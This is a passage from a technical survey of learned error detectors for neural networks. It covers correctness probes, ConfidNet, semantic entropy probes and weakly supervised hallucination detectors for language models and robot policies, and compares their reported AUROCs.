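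*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes scores computed from the output as hard to beat at finding errors. A network with 94% accuracy whose confidence is unrelated to its errors would be a remarkable exception. A fault in the evaluation, such as mismatched labels or badly prepared images, is a more likely explanation, and it could also affect the detector's scores. If output confidence had reached the 0.91 that Zhu and colleagues found, the spectral detector's average of 0.79 would have been 12 points below that baseline.

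## Detectors trained on correct and incorrect answers

Most of the detectors so far start from an idea of what an error looks like, such as features far from the training examples or layers that disagree. A detector can also learn this from marked answers, in four steps:

1. Run the frozen base model on inputs with known answers and store its hidden features.
2. Mark each of its answers right (1) or wrong (0).
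3. Train a small model to predict the mark from the features.
4. Use the small model's output as the score for new inputs.

The simplest choice for step 3 is a linear probe fitted by logistic regression:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the vector of hidden features. Training sets one weight per feature (w) and a constant (b). The weights define a direction in feature space along which right and wrong answers separate.

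### A probe at every layer

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) described an early detector of this kind in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 30,000 for the base model, 10,000 for the detector and 10,000 for tuning, so the detector could learn from errors on images that the base model had not trained on. This split lowered the base model's accuracy to 90.4%, from the 92.5% reported for the usual training set.

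Their detector first classifies the image with 17 probes at different depths, like the internal classifiers of Kaya and colleagues. Each probe produces ten class probabilities, so one image yields 170 numbers. A second model, the meta-model, then uses the right and wrong marks to learn which patterns in these numbers accompany errors. SelfChecker gives each chosen layer one vote, whereas a meta-model can also learn how much weight to give each layer.

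The table shows AUROCs for meta-models built by gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. For the second column, Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels used to train the base model and the detector with random wrong ones. The test labels stayed correct.

| Score | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Meta-model using output probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
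| Meta-model using all probes | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, adding the hidden layers did not improve error prediction, and a logistic regression on the probes did worse than output confidence (0.88). With wrong labels, the base model's accuracy fell to 77.4%, and adding the hidden layers raised the AUROC by 8 points over the output probabilities alone.

The second result is surprising because the marks were also inaccurate. If the base model was as accurate on the detector's images as on the test images, about half of the answers marked wrong were right. But random marking errors do not change the ranking that a detector should learn. An answer with error probability e is marked wrong with probability about 0.3 + 0.67e, which still rises with e. Marking errors that depend on the input, such as those of a grader who always misjudges one class, can change the ranking.

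### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

A right-or-wrong label is the same for a near miss and a gross error. ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues' detector, is instead trained to predict the probability that the base model gives to the true class. Suppose a network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5 and "husky" 0.4, and the photograph shows a husky. The network's confidence in its answer is 0.5 and the right-or-wrong label is 0, but ConfidNet's target is 0.4. If the network had given "husky" only 0.01, the label would still be 0 but the target would be 0.01.

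The target comes with two guarantees for a classifier with K classes:

- If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have more.
- If the true class has a probability below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the largest of K probabilities is always at least 1/K.

Between these limits, a wrong answer can have a higher target than a right one. For example, if the network gives a wrong class 0.55 and the true class 0.45, its answer is wrong and the target is 0.45. If it gives the true class 0.4 and three others 0.2 each, its answer is right but the target is only 0.4. Corbière and colleagues found very little of this overlap on CIFAR-10. They also tried dividing the target by output confidence, which gives 1 for every right answer and less than 1 for every wrong one. This version did worse on CIFAR-10 but better on street scenes, where every pixel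 is a training example and errors are plentiful.

The true class is unknown for a new image, so ConfidNet has to estimate the target from hidden features. It passes the features before the output layer through five further layers, which produce a number c between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability of the true class for image i. The base model stays frozen. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues adjust a copy of its feature layers to improve the estimate. On CIFAR-100, this second stage accounted for more than half of ConfidNet's improvement over output confidence on a precision-based measure that treats errors as the cases to find.

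Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the image experiments over five training runs. ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and 0.872 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.912 and 0.859 for output confidence. Across the five combinations of network and dataset, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The trust score, which uses distances to training examples, did worse than output confidence on both CIFAR datasets.

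The graded target accounts for only part of this gain. On the precision-based measure, ConfidNet scored 0.499 on CIFAR-10 with the graded target and 0.480 with right-or-wrong marks. On street scenes, it scored 0.505 and 0.490. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the graded target helps because it carries more information per image, which matters when errors are few.

With unlimited data, right-or-wrong marks would be the better target. A detector trained on them would learn the true chance that each answer is right, which gives the best possible ranking. A detector trained on the graded target would learn the average of that target over the classes the image might belong to. Suppose the base model's probabilities are exactly correct, and it assigns class probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to one image and 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 to another. The second answer is more likely to be right, but the average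 target is 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 for the first image and 0.62² + 0.19² + 0.19² = 0.46 for the second, so the detector would rank the first answer higher.

### Too few errors to learn from

ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability that the base model assigns to the true class. When the base model is right, this probability equals its output confidence, because the true class is also the predicted class. ConfidNet can therefore learn something beyond output confidence only from the base model's errors, which are rare on training images.

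The base model has a higher error rate on held-out images than on its training images, but there are usually fewer held-out images. Corbière and colleagues compared training ConfidNet on the base model's training images with training it on a held-out tenth. The table shows the precision-based measure.

| Dataset and network | Training images | Held-out tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.573 | 0.334 |
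| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.439 | 0.342 |
| House numbers | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| Street scenes | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The number of errors explains much of this pattern. The digit networks were more than 97% accurate, so 6,000 held-out digits would contain fewer than 180 errors. The CIFAR-100 network was 95.6% accurate on its training images and 66.0% on held-out ones. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images were held out, they would contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 in the other 45,000. A larger held-out set would provide more errors but leave fewer images for training the base model.

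Another response is to give rare examples more weight. Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, argue that a detector trained mostly on right answers gives low uncertainty to everything. They multiply each image's squared error by

(1 − share of training images with a similar target)^γ

With γ = 1, an image gets a weight of 0.1 if its target resembles those of 90% of the training set, and 0.99 if its target resembles those of only 1%.

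On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.856 for ConfidNet. But their output-confidence baseline was 0.842, well below the 0.915 that Corbière and colleagues found in 2019. On CIFAR-100, house numbers and handwritten digits, Li and colleagues' AUROCs for output confidence, the trust score and ConfidNet match the 2019 figures exactly, so they probably copied them. They also adjust the classifier in their last training stage, so their gains may come partly from comparing classifiers that make different errors.

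### Marked answers from language models

With a language model, the method must also handle answers of varying length. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, take hidden features from a middle layer at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the question and of the answer. For LLaMA2-7B, this gives 8,192 numbers per answer. They add 20 summaries of the output probabilities, such as the average entropy over the answer.

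A small detector can perform poorly with so many features, so Liu and colleagues first select 300 of those from the hidden layers. They choose 100 by each of three criteria: correlation with the mark, mutual information with it (which also captures nonlinear relationships), and weight in a linear fit that sets most weights to zero. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts the mark.

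Liu and colleagues argue that hidden features should help more with language models than with ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained with unlimited data and the usual loss would output the true class probabilities, so its features would add nothing. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a token's probability is not the probability that an answer is true. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the loss function, but next-token training normally uses the same kind of loss and differs in what the model predicts.

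The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In the last column, all features come from a second model that is given the question and the finished answer. The second model is Gemma-7B for the two LLaMA models' answers and LLaMA2-7B for Gemma's.

| Base model | Best score without training | Trained on output features | Trained on output and hidden features | Trained on a second model's features |
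|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |

Adding hidden features improved a detector already trained on output features by 1.3 to 8.6 points. They helped most with LLaMA2-7B, whose output scores were the worst at ranking its answers. Shin and Kim found a similar pattern with image classifiers.

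Gemma's features predicted LLaMA2-7B's errors better than LLaMA2-7B's own features did. Gemma had no access to LLaMA2-7B's internal state, so this detector must be relying on whether the answer looks true. A detector that uses the base model's own features may partly do the same. The approach is also useful for a commercial model whose hidden features are not public, because anyone can run an open model on its answers.

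Liu and colleagues labelled an answer correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, which mislabelled some answers. For example, Gemma-7B's answer "Acoustical" was labelled wrong because it shared no words with the reference, "Acoustics". The detector's lead over untrained scores also shrank when they trained it on one question-answering dataset and tested it on another. It was within about a point of the best untrained score for Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but kept a large lead for LLaMA2-7B.

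### Scoring a question before the model answers

A detector that works before the model answers could save the computation needed to generate a poor answer. Liu and colleagues found that features of the question alone did consistently worse than features that included the answer, and concluded that the question features did not contain enough information. In 2025, researchers tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that question features could still be useful.

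They fed each question to the model and stored the hidden features at the end of the question, before the model produced any token of its answer. They then let the model answer, marked the result and averaged the stored features separately for right and wrong answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in feature space, and a new question's score is how far its features lie along it:

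w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = w · h

Suppose two features average (2, 1) for right answers and (1, 3) for wrong ones. Then w, the difference between these averages, is (1, −2). A question with features (2, 2) scores 2 − 4 = −2, and the midpoint between the averages scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, so the question falls slightly on the "right" side. Unlike logistic regression, this difference-of-means probe needs no fitting beyond the two averages, which helps when labels are scarce.

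The researchers chose one layer for each model using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The AUROC levelled off in the middle layers of most models, and the best layers ranged from layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then varied the number of TriviaQA questions used to compute the direction, with ten repeats at each size. About 160 labelled questions were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Simple arithmetic needed the most examples. Someone with only 160 labels could not use 10,000 questions to choose a layer, but the plateau suggests that a layer somewhat past the middle would often work.

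To test whether the probe used more than the wording of the question, it was compared with a question-only model, a logistic regression trained on the same marks but with features of the question text computed without the base model. Each base model was also asked to state its confidence. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six base models. The probe and the question-only model were trained only on TriviaQA.

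| Test questions | Difference-of-means probe | Question-only model | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The question-only model was slightly better on TriviaQA but worse on most of the new datasets. The probe beat the better of the two alternatives by 6 to 12 points on birth years and by 7 to 22 points on cities, depending on the base model. It lost on some individual models. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91 on arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for the probe, and the question-only model beat the probe on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B.

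The question-only model's advantage on familiar questions is larger than the table suggests. A version built from boosted decision trees beat the probe on TriviaQA for all six base models, by 3 to 11 points, but did worse than the logistic version on most of the new datasets. Predicting errors from the question text may therefore work better than a difference-of-means probe when there are plenty of labels from the target questions. The probe's advantage is on questions of a different kind from the labelled ones.

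Directions computed from different datasets were mostly at right angles to each other. The TriviaQA direction transferred best overall, perhaps because its questions are varied. Directions from narrower datasets sometimes transferred well, as between the datasets about cities and notable people, but often did not.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, which the researchers counted as wrong. These questions had the lowest scores, below those the models attempted and got wrong. The direction may therefore represent confidence more than correctness. When Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, the question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. Refusals also make the probe's task easier, and they are obvious once the model has replied.

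### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across the six models. A direction learned from trivia may not transfer to problems with several steps. This explains the result better than the researchers' suggestion that recalling facts and doing arithmetic may involve different internal signals, since the same probe did well on simple arithmetic. The TriviaQA direction classified GSM8K answers as right or wrong with about 50% accuracy, compared with 65% to 67% for a direction computed from GSM8K itself.

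Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained logistic probes on mathematics answers marked correct or incorrect, again using features taken before the model answered. The AUROC, averaged over GSM8K and two harder datasets, ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 across models and settings. These averages are noisy because AIME-2025, one of the harder datasets, has only 30 problems. Most probes beat simple baselines, but for one small Qwen model, question length alone reached 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

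The signal weakened when a model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest to the highest, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to fix or introduce mistakes, and features taken before the answer cannot reflect these changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present but harder to extract with a linear probe, because a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest level. But at the middle level, the network reached 0.67, compared with the linear probe's 0.70.

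A probe's score can save money even when it is imperfect. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models would answer each question. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, this method matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

Code suits this method because tests can automatically label each program as correct or incorrect. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a logistic probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task at its first attempt. The model solved 178 of the 444 tasks. Each training split had only about 355 tasks for 2,560 hidden features, so Di Cicco first compressed the features with principal component analysis. The average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881. It fell to 0.842 after removing the part of the features that could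 be linearly predicted from prompt length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

That control does not rule out every simple cue. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need a long program. Lugoloobi and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. Their probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models, but a linear model using only the words in the prompt reached 0.84 and 0.86. For GPT-OSS-20B, which solved more than three quarters of the tasks, the probe's AUROC was about 0.7.

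Reading the features shortly after the model starts to reason is a compromise between scoring the question and scoring the finished answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on a model that passes its features through the same layers several times. The study fixed the detector and all its thresholds before generating the test data. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden features predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.129 to 0.365. A language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text did better than the surface features, and the hidden features did not beat it at ranking answers to different questions.

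## Training targets that need no human labels

Marking answers by hand takes time, so some researchers train detectors on a target that a machine can compute. Among the layer-based detectors, TULIP learns to predict disagreement between layers, and SNAP-UQ learns to predict the next layer's features. Other targets come from repeated answers, an encyclopedia, or judgements by the base model or another model. A detector learns whatever its target measures, including the target's mistakes.

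### Semantic entropy probes

If a model gives several different answers to the same factual question, most of them are probably wrong. Semantic entropy measures this variation. To compute it, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. They use a separate language model to check whether two answers imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group. If qₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

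semantic entropy = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when A. A. Milne was born, and it answers 1882 (the correct year) seven times, 1892 twice and 1880 once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats. If the model answers 1892 all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered 1882 every time, so semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

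Sampling ten extra answers to every question is expensive. Kossen and colleagues do it only during training:

1. Let the model answer each training question once, and store its hidden features at the end of the question or of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Label the entropy "high" or "low", using the threshold that makes the values within each group most alike.
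4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this label from the stored features.

The probe can be trained on questions without known answers. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model for each new question.

The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values were for Llama-2-7B on biomedical questions, probably because many of these questions have yes-or-no answers. Such answers allow few different meanings, so a probe can do well by recognising the form of the question. An experiment on TriviaQA gives better evidence that the probes track entropy. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer, the average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training questions had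 no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well two kinds of probe predict errors, one trained to predict semantic entropy and the other trained on correctness labels, using the same number of questions for both. On datasets used in training, they performed about equally well, with the average difference in AUROC ranging from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probes, depending on the base model and answer length. On datasets that neither had trained on, the entropy probes led by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Computing semantic entropy from fresh samples still worked better than predicting it with a probe.

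Kossen and colleagues give two possible reasons why probes trained to predict entropy do better on new datasets than probes trained to predict correctness. Entropy depends only on the model, so the model's features are likely to contain it, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model does badly on in the training questions, which helps little when the subjects change.

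### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested several detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's main, wrong answer. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four base models and two question datasets.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
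|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same-dataset probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low AUROC values for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition. A repeated error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can tie with it but never score lower. This limits the AUROC to 0.5, apart from variation between sets of samples. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would have the same limit.

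Correctness probes also did worse on repeated errors, but they stayed well above chance. Adding a second model's features helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed steady or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports many repeated errors in newer models, including GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, for 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, all its sampled answers fell into one group. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62.

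Some of these answers may not have been identical, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), which can put two sentences in the same group even if they give different names or figures. The 99% came from summaries of financial texts with easily confused names. On this dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for GPT-5.4, but a measure that kept the degree of similarity between answers reached 0.75. Sampling settings also affect how many errors look consistent. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more errors made with certainty when it sampled answers with less randomness.

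Common misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite such misconceptions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for correctness probes. However, the test paired a right and a wrong answer to each question. Semantic entropy normally gives one score per question, so it could hardly have separated the two answers. On three other, more ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as using its hidden features.

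Repeated errors can make a strict accuracy target unreachable. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with an entropy of zero and 15 of them are wrong. No entropy threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, so the error rate among the most trusted answers cannot fall below 15%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* similarly found that entropy-based scores could not bring Ministral 8B's error rate on biomedical questions below 15% without rejecting almost all answers.

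In a study of four models, combining semantic entropy with a correctness probe usually improved the ranking of answers by likely correctness, although the benefit was unreliable on the hardest medical questions. The two scores had rank correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54 across the models, so each caught errors that the other missed. Neither was always better alone. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.813 for the probe, but for Qwen3 4B it had 0.844, compared with 0.888 for the probe. The combination needs correctness labels, which semantic entropy was meant to avoid.

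### Wikipedia as an answer key

A target from an outside source can mark an error as wrong even if the model would repeat it every time. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, use Wikipedia in this way to train a detector called MIND:

1. Cut an article just before a randomly chosen entity, such as a person or place.
2. Let the base model finish the sentence.
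3. Mark the continuation right if it begins with the missing entity, and wrong if the entity appears nowhere in it.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the mark from the last layer's features at the last token.

This assumes that naming the article's entity is the only correct way to continue. Srey, Wu and Luu, whose detector comes next, give a counterexample in which MIND marks a true statement about Marie Curie's Davy Medal as wrong because it doesn't match the article. The target also misses many errors that don't involve the missing entity. For example, a continuation that begins with the right person but gives a false date is labelled correct.

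Su and colleagues tested MIND on more than 3,300 sentences that six language models had written and human annotators had checked. MIND's scores correlated with the annotators' judgments at 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model. The strongest alternative, which compares repeated samples, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.41. It took about ten times as long as generating the text, while MIND added 3% to the generation time.

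The study also reports an "AUC" for each method, but it is probably not AUROC. For the model GPT-J, one baseline has an AUC of 0.70 despite a slightly negative correlation with the human marks. Guessing would give an area of about 0.70 under a precision-recall curve, because about 70% of GPT-J's sentences were true.

MIND works best when its training text comes from the model it will monitor. For OPT-7B, the correlation was 0.48 when MIND was trained on the model's own continuations and 0.33 when it was trained on those of a Llama 2 chat model. New continuations are easy to produce, but accuracy on the automatic labels levelled off after rising from 69% with 1,024 continuations to 72% with 4,096.

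### The model's own judgement

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduces IRIS, a method that prompts the base model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true and then give a probability. This probability becomes a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1. A small neural network learns to predict it from the hidden features at the end of the model's reasoning.

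The stated probabilities contain mistakes, so IRIS moves each target part of the way towards the network's current prediction:

target = β · stated probability + (1 − β) · prediction

If β is 0.8, a stated probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Mixing in the prediction keeps isolated mistakes in the labels from having too much influence.

The table shows accuracy in percent when Llama-3.1-8B checks the statements. True-False contains mostly simple factual statements, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's responses to difficult questions, and HELM contains the sentences that Su and colleagues collected.

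| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 52.4 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
| Asking the model to reason and decide | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| IRIS features with human labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

IRIS came within a point of the accuracy achieved with human labels on the simple statements, but fell 6 to 9 points short on the other two datasets. The soft labels are presumably less accurate there, since the model was much worse at judging those statements directly. Some of the accuracies may also reflect an imbalance between true and false statements in the data. On one part of HaluEval2, IRIS and two detectors trained on human labels all scored exactly 93.22%, which could happen if each gave every statement the same label.

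MIND's near-chance results come from an unfavourable test. Srey and colleagues took its features from Llama-3.1-8B rather than from the models that wrote the text. Su and colleagues had already shown that such a mismatch hurts performance. The results still show that MIND is a poor choice for checking text from an unknown source.

IRIS reached 84.6% when trained on only 32 statements from True-False, and 86.3% when trained on 32 statements that the model wrote itself. Both figures are below the 87.5% from asking the model directly. IRIS also has to generate a chain of reasoning for every statement it checks, while a semantic entropy probe can use features the model has already computed.

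Scattered mistakes in the soft labels, like random errors in right-or-wrong marks, don't necessarily mislead the probe. But the probe cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. If the model marks a common myth as true every time it checks the claim, the soft label is close to 1 and the probe learns to score the myth as true.

### Another model's verdict

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to label its training data. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about short passages, including some whose answers were not in the passage. Mistral-7B then labelled each answer by judging whether the passage supported it.

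The researchers also computed a simpler label by comparing each answer with human-written reference answers, first by word matching and then by embedding similarity. They stored this label but did not train on it. The two labels tended to disagree on borderline answers, such as paraphrases that went slightly beyond the passage.

The best of five detectors had an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 separate answers. The simplest, which averages the features over all layers and tokens, reached 0.744. These figures measure agreement with Mistral-7B, because its verdicts also serve as the test labels. If Mistral-7B regularly marks a certain kind of wrong answer as correct, a detector that makes the same mistake scores higher. Mistakes in automatic grading can also make the probe worse. The target is also narrower than correctness, since a true answer that the passage does not support counts as an error.

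### Successful robot runs

Recording a robot's failures can be dangerous, and robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector trained only on successful runs. FIPER monitors the robot's policy, the neural network that turns camera images into a short sequence of planned movements.

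FIPER measures how unfamiliar a scene is with random network distillation, the method Lee and Har use to compute their imitation error. One network learns to match the outputs of a fixed random network, using the policy's hidden features from successful runs as input. Its error on a scene is that scene's unfamiliarity score.

Unfamiliar scenes do not always lead to failure, so FIPER also samples many plans for the same scene and measures their entropy. The entropy is low if the plans form a few tight clusters, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and higher if they are scattered. FIPER adds up the unfamiliarity and entropy scores separately over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

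Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. On average, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Its score, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.78. Unfamiliarity alone scored 0.67, plan entropy alone 0.74, and the best earlier method 0.69. FIPER's score ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair.

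A theorem limits how often FIPER raises false alarms on new successful runs under the original conditions, but no such limit applies to missed failures. The theorem also doesn't cover the type of threshold used for the 35% figure. Römer and colleagues found that with a type it does cover, FIPER raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures.

FIPER is likely to miss a failure when the scene looks familiar and the sampled plans agree on the wrong movement. A similar problem occurs when a language model repeats the same wrong answer.

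### Labels for checking

These methods avoid most of the annotation needed for training, but testing them still requires correctness labels. Su and colleagues had two people annotate each sentence to test MIND. Labels can also influence a detector's design. Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's window length and threshold type by its performance across the test tasks, so recorded failures affected the detector even though it did not train on them.

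A random sample of answers is reasonable for estimating AUROC, but it may include few of the errors that a target misses. For a semantic entropy probe, it makes sense to label some of the answers with the lowest predicted entropy, because those are the ones a user would accept. If 30 of 200 such answers were wrong, their error rate would be about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%. More unlabelled questions would not reveal this error rate, because repeated errors and right answers would still have the same target.

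## Why a few labels can be enough, and when they are not

The hidden features of a language model can have 4,096 dimensions or more, yet about 160 labelled questions were enough for a difference-of-means probe to rank answers well. The usual explanation has three premises:

1. The base model has already learned useful features from a large amount of data.
2. Right and wrong answers differ along only a few directions of those features.
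3. A detector with few free parameters can find those directions from a few examples.

Typicality scores need few or no correctness labels for a different reason. They are based on what normal features look like in the base model's own training data, so correctness labels are needed only for small adjustments, if at all, such as setting the single weight in CANARY's fusion rule. But if the inputs the model gets wrong don't have unusual features, more training data won't help these scores identify them.

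### Features learned in advance

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes a direct test of the first premise. Researchers showed a network trained on ImageNet a few examples of two new kinds of object, such as coatis and numbats. They then assigned each further image to the kind whose average features were nearer to its own, much as a difference-of-means probe does.

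Accuracy was very high with the trained network but poor with an untrained network or with raw pixels. Each case used the same number of labels, so the advantage came from the earlier training. More elaborate classifiers, such as support vector machines, did no better than the averages.

Correctness may be harder to learn from a few labels than a new kind of object, because training an image classifier pushes different kinds of objects apart in feature space but does not do the same for the classifier's right and wrong answers.

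Useful information can also be present but hard to extract. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) sorted short texts into six emotions using features from a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. With the full training set, accuracy was 34% using the last layer, 38% using the best single layer, and 73% using a small network that combined all the layers. The paper reports that the method remained effective in tests with 1 to 1,024 examples per label.

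They call the added network lightweight because it has at most 0.1% as many parameters as the language model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that limit is 8 million, which can be far more than the number of labels available to train it.

### How many labels it takes to find a direction

An example shows why the second premise matters. Suppose the features of right and wrong answers form two Gaussian groups in d dimensions, each with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. A difference-of-means probe estimates the centres by averaging the features of n₁ right answers and those of n₀ wrong ones.

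Each average misses the true centre slightly in every dimension. Together, these misses add a random vector with a squared length of about d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) to the probe's direction. The average scores of the two groups then differ by about s standard deviations:

s = D² / √(D² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

AUROC ≈ Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 2, a probe that knew the true centres would have an AUROC of 0.92. A probe fitted to 80 labels per group has an AUROC of 0.89 in 50 dimensions but only 0.61 in 4,096. The length of the random vector depends on the ratio of dimensions to labels, so reaching 0.89 in 4,096 dimensions would take about 6,550 labels per group.

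*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proved a similar result for a classifier that also divides each feature by its estimated variance. Even if each feature's average is estimated accurately, the small errors add up. With enough features, the classifier can do no better than guessing, even when the two groups are perfectly separable. Fan and Fan recommend keeping only the features whose averages differ most between the groups, relative to the standard error of the difference.

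The spherical model underestimates how well a probe can work with few labels, at least for some language models. The difference-of-means probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 when trained on all the available TriviaQA questions. If the features were spherical with 4,096 dimensions, a probe with this AUROC would fall below 0.55 when trained on only 80 right and 80 wrong answers. The actual probe still worked well with about 160 labels, so the features must contain much less irrelevant variation, relative to the gap between the groups, than the spherical model assumes.

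### What counts as few dimensions

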